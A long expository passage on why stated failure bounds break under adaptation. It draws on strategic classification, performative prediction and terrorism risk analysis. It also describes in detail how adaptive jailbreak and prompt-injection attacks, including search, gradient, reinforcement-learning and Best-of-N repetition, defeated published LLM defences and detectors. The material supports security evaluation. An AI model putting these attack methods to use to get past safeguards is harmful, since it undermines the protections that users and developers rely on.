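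A filter can have a low ε because it has few blind spots, or because it has many that ordinary traffic rarely reaches. Tests on recorded traffic give both filters the same score, but an attacker can find a blind spot far more easily in the filter that has many.

### When a small share of traffic changes completely

The multiplying rule works badly when most traffic stays the same and a little of it becomes entirely new. Here the *total variation distance* is more useful. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. If the distance between P and Q is d, then

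Q(failure) ≤ ε + d,

because the probability of failure is one of the probabilities that can differ by at most d.

Suppose an attacker who knows the blind spot writes 1% of the confidential messages and the other 99% follow the old mix. The distance is just under 0.01, so the bound is about 0.011. The true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, which is also about 0.011. Suppose instead that 0.1% of messages start arriving in a format the recorded traffic never contained. The multiplying rule then gives no bound because r is infinite, but the distance is 0.001, so the failure rate is at most 0.002.

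The multiplying rule gives a tighter bound when changes are broad but mild. If half of the 1,000 types become 1.9 times as common and the other half become a tenth as common, r is 1.9 and the failure rate is at most 0.0019. The distance is 0.45, so the adding rule gives a bound of 0.451, which is too loose to be useful. When the assumptions of both rules hold, an analyst can compute both bounds and report the lower one.

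When ε is small, even a small total variation distance matters, because a shift of one percentage point is ten times the mail filter's failure rate. Engineers often know the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, and can convert it to a bound on total variation. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), which limits how far a learning system's performance can move when its policy changes, uses the standard inequality d ≤ √(KL/2). Under this inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0002 allows a total variation distance as large as 0.01.

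### People who want a decision, not a failure

The traffic can shift even if nobody wants a leak. Hardt and colleagues start from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school used the number of books to select students, parents could acquire books nobody reads to improve their children's chances. The authors call this gaming, and stress that it need not be dishonest or against the rules.

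They model it as a game called *strategic classification*, in which people change their features to obtain a decision. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects. The other, Contestant, sees it and may change their features at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant gains from turning a rejection into an acceptance only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants the decision to match what Contestant deserved *before* the change.

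The cost of changing a message largely determines how far the traffic can move. In the paper's experiments on review spam from a Brazilian social network, removing a link to malware would have defeated the purpose of a spammer's message. The paper's method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost was badly estimated. For the mail assistant, the cost may be the minute it takes to save a file in another format. If employees who are tired of blocked attachments move 5% of confidential messages into the missed type, the failure rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.051.

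Jury can anticipate the gaming, but this creates extra work for honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example with a true pass mark of 50. If candidates can raise their scores by at most two points, a published mark of 52 keeps out everyone who is unqualified. Candidates at 50 and 51 are qualified but have to work to reach 52. A stricter mail filter would similarly create work for employees and give them another reason to look for a way around the filter.

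### Models that change the data they meet

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a wider class of feedback that includes strategic classification. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss on D(θ), where loss is a numerical measure of error. A test on old data measures the average loss on a different distribution. The obvious remedy is to collect new data after deployment, retrain, and repeat until the model stops changing.

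A model at which this process would stop is *performatively stable*. In symbols, θ* is stable if

θ* minimises, over all θ, the average loss of θ on D(θ*).

The data stay fixed at D(θ*) while the candidates vary. A *performatively optimal* model instead has the lowest performative risk, which is measured on the data that each candidate would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal values with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simple version, a model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.1θ. The stable value is θ = 0.222, where the forecast and the true probability are both 0.722. The optimal value is θ = 0.25, where the forecast is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.725. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the coin more predictable and lowers the average squared error from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

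Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Without these conditions, it can cycle forever. For example, suppose a filter can watch for only one of two formats, and a sender always uses the other. Each month the company retrains the filter on last month's leaks, so it switches to the format the sender has just abandoned. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) widens the set of learning methods known to reach stability to include any whose average *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, shrinks to zero over time.

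Stability is still a weak safety guarantee. It means only that no other available model would have a lower average loss on the data now arriving. Suppose all confidential traffic has moved to an encrypted format that no available filter can read. Retraining changes nothing, so the current filter is stable even though it misses every leak.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all. In one version of their example, the data sit at the point z = 0.75θ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards the stable value of 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each round therefore raises the performative risk, even though it lowers the loss on the current data. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together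 under certain conditions, but Miller and colleagues point out that in many settings the bound on this distance is too large to be informative.

The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. An attacker who searches for a filter's blind spot breaks this assumption, because even if the filter never changes, they send random guesses before they find the blind spot and the type the filter misses afterwards. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the assumption in one way, by combining the response to the model with shifts that have outside causes.

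### A bound that allows for a response

A failure bound can survive this kind of feedback if someone can limit its strength. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, do this for a decision threshold. In their credit example, a lender automatically approves applicants with a low predicted risk of serious late payment and sends the rest to a human. The lender begins with a threshold so strict that it causes no errors, then loosens it in steps. At each step it adds up three numbers:

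- the error rate that the looser threshold would have on current data
- a margin for sampling error
- a margin for the applicants' response, equal to a constant τ times the change in the threshold

It may loosen the threshold only as far as the total stays within the target. With τ = 1.38, for example, loosening the threshold by 0.1 adds 0.138 to the computed risk. If τ is at least the true sensitivity of the data to the threshold, each successive threshold meets the target with the stated confidence.

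Li and colleagues tested the procedure on real credit records with simulated gaming, in which applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that won approval. The target error rate was 0.3 and the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The procedure met the target when τ was large enough, and also at some smaller values of τ. Because the researchers chose how applicants responded, the experiment tests the procedure but doesn't show how real applicants behave.

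They acknowledge that the sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field. That is plausible for loan applicants, who can change their finances only so much, but much less plausible for an attacker on the mail filter. If the company exempts one more file format from scanning, the filter barely changes, but the attacker can move every message to that format the same day.

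### Three questions to ask of a stated bound

A reader who sees a figure such as "at most one failure in a thousand" can ask who can make the failing inputs more likely, by how much, and with what feedback.

Any party that adapts to the system can break the bound, not just attackers. Old records are a poor guide to who those parties are. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a system, so a test period without manipulation is weak evidence that there are no adversaries.

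Any estimate of how much adaptation raises the failure bound ε needs a number and a reason for it. If something outside the sender's control limits how many times more common any input can become, the new bound is ε multiplied by that limit. If the sender controls only a known share of the traffic, the new bound is ε plus that share. If neither applies and the sender can produce a failing input, the only safe bound for that sender is 1. These bounds are per message, so the chance of at least one failure also depends on the number of tries.

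Feedback determines how soon a sender reaches that limit. A bounced message, a reply from the recipient or a copy of the filter can reveal whether an attempt worked. Hiding the filter helps less than it seems to, because senders can still estimate it from examples. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who do this with a classifier they cannot see.

The same questions apply to the guardrail certificates from Jawad and colleagues. At a target of 0.10, the bound guarantees nothing once attackers can make the missed attacks ten times as common. At a target of 0.30, this takes an increase of a little more than three times.

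## What adaptive attacks do to measured failure rates

Researchers often test a new language model defence on a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported an *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals achieved within a stated number of attempts, near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

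The defences are meant to stop two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has prohibited. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, like the planted email in the mail example.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attacker

The attacks come from four families that all repeat the same steps. The attacker proposes texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to propose better ones. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write attacks and reward it when they work. Search attacks keep a pool of texts and have a language model suggest variations. The fourth family is attacks written by people, which Nasr and colleagues collected through an online contest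 with over 500 participants.

| Type of defence | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: every case tested. MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden test that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case. MELON: 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the method |

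Spotlighting marks trusted text with special markers and tells the model to prioritize it. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks with injected instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95%. Contest participants found another 265 attacks that worked.

Both rates can be correct, because the 1% is an average over a fixed list and the 95% is a lower limit on the failure rate that the best strategy could cause. The search attack raised the failure rate about 95-fold, close to the factor of 100 at which the multiplying rule turns a bound of 0.01 into a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing.

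MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, the instruction for it probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. Against an agent using Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the full method, so keeping the method secret would have prevented only a modest share of the successes.

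The detectors most closely resemble the mail filter. The search attack received a detector's confidence score after each try, which an outside sender would rarely see. But people in the contest had less feedback and still got 123 injections past the detectors under the strictest setting.

These results are little guide to how hard it is to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and state that they did not set out to measure difficulty. Some attacks also had privileged access, such as the model's internals or its output probabilities. The benchmarks differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not mean it is safer than MELON. On one subset of scenarios, the human participants collectively beat every defence, while the search attack had a 69% success rate, but only one of the hundreds of people had to succeed.

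Newer defences do better in some tests. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a method from researchers in Canada, China and Sweden that trains an agent to check each action against what the user asked for. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks worked on them when the model was unprotected, so adaptation explains only part of the gap between 0.5% and 10%. It is also unclear how the method would do against attackers with the budgets Nasr and colleagues allowed.

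### Repetition without learning

An attacker can raise the failure rate without any learning, by repeating a request in random variants. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which Jawad and colleagues later used to test CRISP with repeated queries. It tested up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. The rate rose to 41% within 100 variants and 78% within 10,000.

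Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N tries roughly follows a power law:

−log(success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests on which the attack still fails, so each tenfold increase in tries divides that share by about the same factor. A curve through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, and gives success rates of about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000.

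Hughes and colleagues also used the law to forecast success rates. From the first 1,000 variants, they predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For 7,200 variants, the error was 6.3 points with images and 2.5 with audio. A developer can therefore estimate the effect of a large attack budget by testing a much smaller one. But the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, so a safety guarantee based on them could understate the risk.

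Both sets of experiments tested Circuit Breakers. Random variation broke it on 52% of requests after 10,000 tries, while the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues reached 100%. The comparison is only rough because the budgets and set-ups differed, but it suggests that how well a defense resists repeated random attempts is a poor guide to how well it resists an attacker who learns.

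### Why the average falls so slowly

The power law is surprising because, if tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a request is still unbroken after k tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found in the data from Hughes and colleagues that individual requests do follow this exponential pattern. The power law appears only when the results are averaged over requests of very different difficulty.

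Suppose half of all requests succeed with probability 1/10 per try, a quarter with probability 1/100, an eighth with probability 1/1,000, and so on. After ten tries, most requests in the easiest group have succeeded, but few of the others have. Each further tenfold increase in tries gets through roughly one more group. Because each group is half the size of the previous one, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded roughly halves each time, which is a power law with b ≈ 0.30.

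The table shows the share of requests that remain unbroken. The last column covers a small test set of 15 requests, with eight at 1/10, four at 1/100, two at 1/1,000 and one at 1/10,000.

| Tries | One request with p = 0.001 | Endless mix | Test set of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 63% |
| 100 | 90% | 33% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 16% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 4.1% | 0.0003% |

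Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the share of requests with a success probability below p shrinks like pᵇ as p approaches zero. So the shape of the curve at large budgets depends only on the hardest requests. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no group of very hard requests, since the attack broke every request within the budget, and its resistance fell faster than any power law.

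This makes the hardest requests important to measure, but tests provide the least evidence about them. In 1,000 tries, a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success will almost certainly fail every time, just like one that can never succeed.

### The 2026 dispute over the exponential

Researchers disagree about whether the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it does under strong attacks. Let q be the highest probability of a safe answer that any prompt can reach on a single try. In their model, the share of prompts still unbroken after k tries is roughly

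C × qᵏ × k⁻ᵛ

where C and v are constants. If q is 1, some prompts come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, and only the power law is left. If q is below 1, even the safest prompt fails at some minimum rate, and the exponential qᵏ takes over.

Halder and colleagues propose that adding a strong attack text to every prompt pushes q below 1. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, q under attack was about 0.9, which would leave at most 0.5% of prompts unbroken after 50 tries. The share of unbroken prompts also fell much faster for other open models with attack texts added, while the decline for a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

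Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects both parts of this account. He attacked small open models with up to 400 prompts and up to 10,000 random variants of each. The exponent kept changing, rising from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli replaces the power law with a five-parameter model of how difficulty varies across prompts. Fitted on up to 100 tries, it predicted the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2. A rival formula was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2 on the two language models he compared.

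Biroli attributes the exponential to small datasets, and the 15 requests in the table show how it arises. By 10,000 tries only the hardest request still matters, so from then on the average falls exponentially, as it would for a single request. Biroli also tried random subsets of his prompts, and larger subsets followed the general curve for longer before departing from it, as his explanation predicts.

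His evidence also has weak points. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and for one of them, a human audit agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks that his main automated judge flagged. With a stricter judge, the numbers in his fitted model changed, but its predictions held up.

Biroli's variants were random noise, whereas Halder and colleagues found the exponential with texts optimised to break models, so his results don't rule out a real exponential under their attack. But his explanation could also account for their curves, because a strong attack text makes the hardest prompt in a finite set easier, and the crossover then happens after fewer tries. Repeating the optimised attack on much larger sets of prompts would help to settle this. If the crossover kept moving to higher numbers of tries, dataset size would be the likelier cause.

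For a company protecting one particular file, the curve for that file may matter more than the benchmark average. That curve is exponential if the tries are independent, whichever side is right.

### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how the success rate grows with more attempts.

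The next table lists prompt-injection results from three system cards (the safety reports Anthropic publishes with new models) and a public tracker run by Gray Swan. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

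| Date | System | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | – | 0% within 200 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% within 15 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
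| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% within 15 |
| Late 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% within 15 |

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack attempt while writing code but failed in most cases while operating a graphical interface. A single failure rate for the model would hide this difference between settings.

If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The reported 33.6% is close to the first figure, but the reported 63% is well below the second. This pattern would appear if some targets were easier than others, or if the attempts resembled each other, because a model that resists one attempt is likely to resist a similar one.

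Resistance has improved on at least one test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. But a rate at one attempt budget doesn't show how many targets would fall with more attempts. The 2.0% could mean that each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success against any target, in which case 74% of targets would fall within 1,000 attempts. It could also mean that 2% of targets are easy to break and the rest are unbreakable, so further attempts would achieve nothing. Rates at several budgets would help distinguish these cases.

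Dziemian (2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest developed with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI companies. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once. The published success rates are averages over all attempts by skilled and unskilled participants, so they don't show what one determined participant can do with a given budget.

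### Effort as a measure of security

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed a more general way to measure resistance to attack. Reliability engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues suggested treating a security breach as a kind of failure and measuring the attacker's effort before a breach instead of running time. They called the proposal tentative and left important questions open, including whether the comparison with reliability is valid.

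Let E be the effort needed for the first breach. The natural measure is then Pr(E ≤ e), the probability of a breach with effort at most e. The success rate within a given number of attempts is one such measure, with effort counted in attempts.

For the mail filter, the average effort ranges from one try to 1,000, depending on what the attacker knows, so an effort figure depends on both the filter and the kind of attacker. The average can also mislead, since an attacker who draws types at random needs 1,000 tries on average but has a 10% chance of succeeding within the first 105.

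A large number of attack queries may test only a few distinct ideas. Help Net Security reports that one automated attack tool found 7,132 working injections against a small model and another found 4,282. When researchers retrained the model on each collection, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in up to 47.5% of the 40 hard tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other version. The researchers think many of the attacks were rewordings of the same few tricks. If so, thousands of failed attempts may also have tested only a handful of ideas.

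Money and time better reflect what limits a real attacker. Hughes and colleagues estimate that trying 100 variants on GPT-4o costs $9 and gives a 50% success rate. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence within a day, the defence should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense, because breaking good cryptography takes more computation than current technology can supply. Such a defence can still stop an attacker who would gain less than the attack costs, so the company needs to estimate what its files are worth to an attacker.

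A measurement of the effort needed to attack a system can also become out of date without any change to the system. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 variants to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After they combined their method with another published jailbreak, they needed only 274 to reach the same rate. An organisation that had relied on the first figure would have overestimated the number of variants an attacker needed by a factor of more than 20.

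After the first breach, later ones can take almost no effort. Nasr and colleagues note that one gradient method uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a short piece of text. But once an attacker has found a text that works on many requests, anyone can copy it. Effort to first breach is therefore most useful when a single breach would be a disaster, or when the company can fix each vulnerability before others exploit it.

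Failed attacks by one group do not limit how often another group's attacks will succeed. Willison (2026) makes this point about an experiment in which about 6,000 prompt injections failed. By the sampling rule for test messages, 6,000 independent failures would give a 95% upper bound of 0.0005 on the chance that an attempt succeeds, but only for further attempts of the same kind. Willison accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

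People also have to agree on what counts as a breach. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, while Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The measured effort would be small under the hacker's definition and still unknown under Anthropic's. A breach is easier to define for the mail company, because a confidential file has either left or it hasn't.

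Effort measures are more useful when the defender can limit the number of tries. If the mail company blocks each sender after 100 tries, someone who picks types at random has a 9.5% chance of getting a file out. Using ten accounts raises that chance to 63%, so the limit has to cover the combined tries of all senders who might be working together.

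## Can an attacker's choices be given probabilities?

Before the mail company pays for a better filter, it will want to know how likely an attack is. For accidents, engineers answer this question with *probabilistic risk analysis*, which assigns a probability to each event that could lead to a disaster and combines them. The US government tried the same approach for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which led risk analysts to argue about whether an attacker's choices can have probabilities the way equipment failures do.

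### The case for treating attacks like accidents

The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review it. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) summarises the reviewers' criticisms, among them that the assessment failed to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

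Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They start from a common formula:

Risk = Pr(attack) × Pr(success, given an attack) × loss from a successful attack

If an attack has a 10% chance of happening this year, would succeed 30% of the time and would then kill 1,000 people, the risk is 30 expected deaths.

Ezell and colleagues treat every probability as a degree of belief that depends on what the analyst currently knows. They see "no fundamental difference" between an engineer's estimate of a pump's failure rate, based on test records, and an intelligence analyst's estimate of the probability of an attack, based on reports about a terrorist group.

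They also argue that officials already rely on forecasts of attacks, and that numbers make these forecasts clearer. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a 65% chance, but the State Department had understood the chance to be much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues on the estimate what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

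Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, and say analysts should reassess the probabilities after any new defence. But they think it is nearly impossible to find out whether terrorists know about a defence or have changed their plans because of it. This concession is serious because officials choosing between defences need to know how likely each attack will be once a defence is in place.

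### An attacker who does research

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers act on their own knowledge, which may differ from the analyst's. In their main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and both sides know this. Either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded.

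The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. The attacker only wants the attack to succeed. The defences do not change the chance of success, so the attacker has no reason to respond to them.

A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to work. The analyst would then assign attack probabilities of 0 to A and 1 to B, and spend the whole budget defending B.

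Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Compared with no defence, the expected number of lives saved is:

Defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Defending both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives. The analyst had the right success rates for both attacks, but ignored what the attacker could learn.

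If the attacker can research both attacks and prefers A when both would work, the probability of A is 0.3 and the probability of B is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With probability 0.28, neither would work and the attacker gives up. The probabilities of attacks A and B can thus be (0, 1), (0.4, 0.6) or (0.3, 0.42), depending on research the defender may know nothing about. Research matters only if it could change the attacker's choice. For example, if it could move the estimate for B only to 0.4 or 0.8, and the estimate for A only to 0.25 or 0.35, B would remain the better option in every case.

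The table extends the example to every defence and shows the expected number of deaths.

| Defence | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Only A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Only B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

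Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*. The defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what they know, and picks the defence whose highest expected loss is lowest. Here that means splitting the defence. But if the attacker can't do any useful research, splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths than defending only B.

A supporter of probabilities could reply that the attacker's research should have a probability too. Let q be the chance that the attacker can research B, and assume that otherwise no research is possible. Defending only B then leads to 60,000 + 120,000q expected deaths, and splitting leads to 120,000 + 24,000q. Defending only B is therefore better if q is below 0.625. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and they object to analyses that leave it out. But the best defence depends on q, and the defender may have little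 evidence about it.

Brown and Cox's numbers don't support their conclusion that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks. They reason that only then might no attack take place. The chance of an attack does fall to 0.72, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. With no defence, the expected death toll is 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker can't research either attack.

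### When the attacker knows the assessment

An attacker may also find out what the analysts concluded. Suppose they rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult, and so chooses the third. Brown and Cox call such an estimate *self-defeating*, because the attacks the analysts considered most likely now have a probability of zero.

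An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Attackers who don't know what will work may try whatever the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then predict the attack as well as an expert one, so a correct prediction would not be evidence that the experts understood the threat.

Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both effects, but it would not help with attacks A and B, because the attacker in that example never sees the analysis.

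The attacker's patience also makes it hard to estimate the second term in the risk formula, the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose this chance changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker who requires at least 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who requires at least 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't estimate the success rate from the defences alone.

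### What attack records leave out

Basing probabilities on past attacks instead of expert opinion can still lead a defender to protect the wrong target. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented table of records, in which each cell shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
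| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both elite and ordinary attackers. But A looks four times as effective overall, because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of the B attacks. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

A defender who sees only the totals would strengthen the defences against A and expect the success rate to fall towards 11% as attackers switched to B. If all of them switched and each group kept its own success rate for B, about 1,029 of the 2,111 attacks (49%) would succeed, up from 615 (29%) before the change.

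The pooled success rates from Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest can have the same weakness.

In a letter responding to the criticism, Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have. For instance, an analyst who doesn't know that there are two groups of attackers cannot correct the totals.

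Another complaint in the letter was that toy examples do not show whether the critics' methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox respond that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. That is correct, but their examples do not show how often conventional analysis picks the wrong defence in practice. Ezell and colleagues had also made a more modest claim, that no single method was sufficient.

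Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as showing that expert forecasts of political events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military project that aimed to predict political crises with 80% accuracy, but Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of the project that found naive models came close to this target by relying mainly on past values. Such a model misses every new conflict because it assumes that current conditions will continue. This evidence concerns wars and political crises, so it is only an indirect guide to how well analysts can predict terrorist attacks.

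### Modelling the attacker's own decision

Analysts can also derive the probability of an attack from a model of how the attacker decides. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares several approaches to screening shipping containers for radioactive material, including game theory, event trees that assign a probability to each step of an attack, and combined methods. Merrick and Parnell found that estimating the probabilities of an attacker's choices is a complex judgement, especially when the attacker responds to the defence. Methods that model the attacker's decision help by dividing this judgement into smaller ones, and they show how the risk shifts when the defence changes.

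Rios Insua, Rios and Banks developed one such method, *adversarial risk analysis*, from statistical risk analysis and game theory in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The analyst states their beliefs about the attacker's aims, abilities and expectations, then works out which attack the attacker would choose. Because the analyst is uncertain about these inputs, the result is a probability for each possible attack.

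Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, use the method to decide whether to put undercover marshals on US flights. In their example, officials believe a hijacking would succeed with probability 0.1 with marshals on board and 0.8 without them. The officials score each outcome from 0 to 100. Without marshals, a safe outcome scores 100 and a successful hijacking scores 10. With marshals, the scores drop to 80 and 0 because of factors such as cost.

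To predict whether terrorists will attempt a hijacking, the officials need to estimate three things:

- how much the terrorists value each outcome
- how likely they think a hijacking is to succeed, with and without marshals
- how likely they think it is that marshals are on board

The officials give most of these a range of possible values. A computer draws a value from each range, works out whether the terrorists would do better to attack, and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of rounds in which attacking is the better choice becomes the probability of an attack.

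The officials consider two classes of terrorist and think there is an 80% chance that they face Class I. In the simulation, the probability of attack is 0.84 for Class I and 0.39 for Class II. The overall probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. This gives an expected score of 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without, so the officials should use marshals.

If the probability of an attack is a rather than 0.75, the expected score is 80 − 8a with marshals and 100 − 72a without them, so marshals are the better choice whenever a is above about 0.31. Even if every terrorist belonged to Class II, the officials would make the same decision, although the advantage of using marshals would shrink from 28 points to 5.

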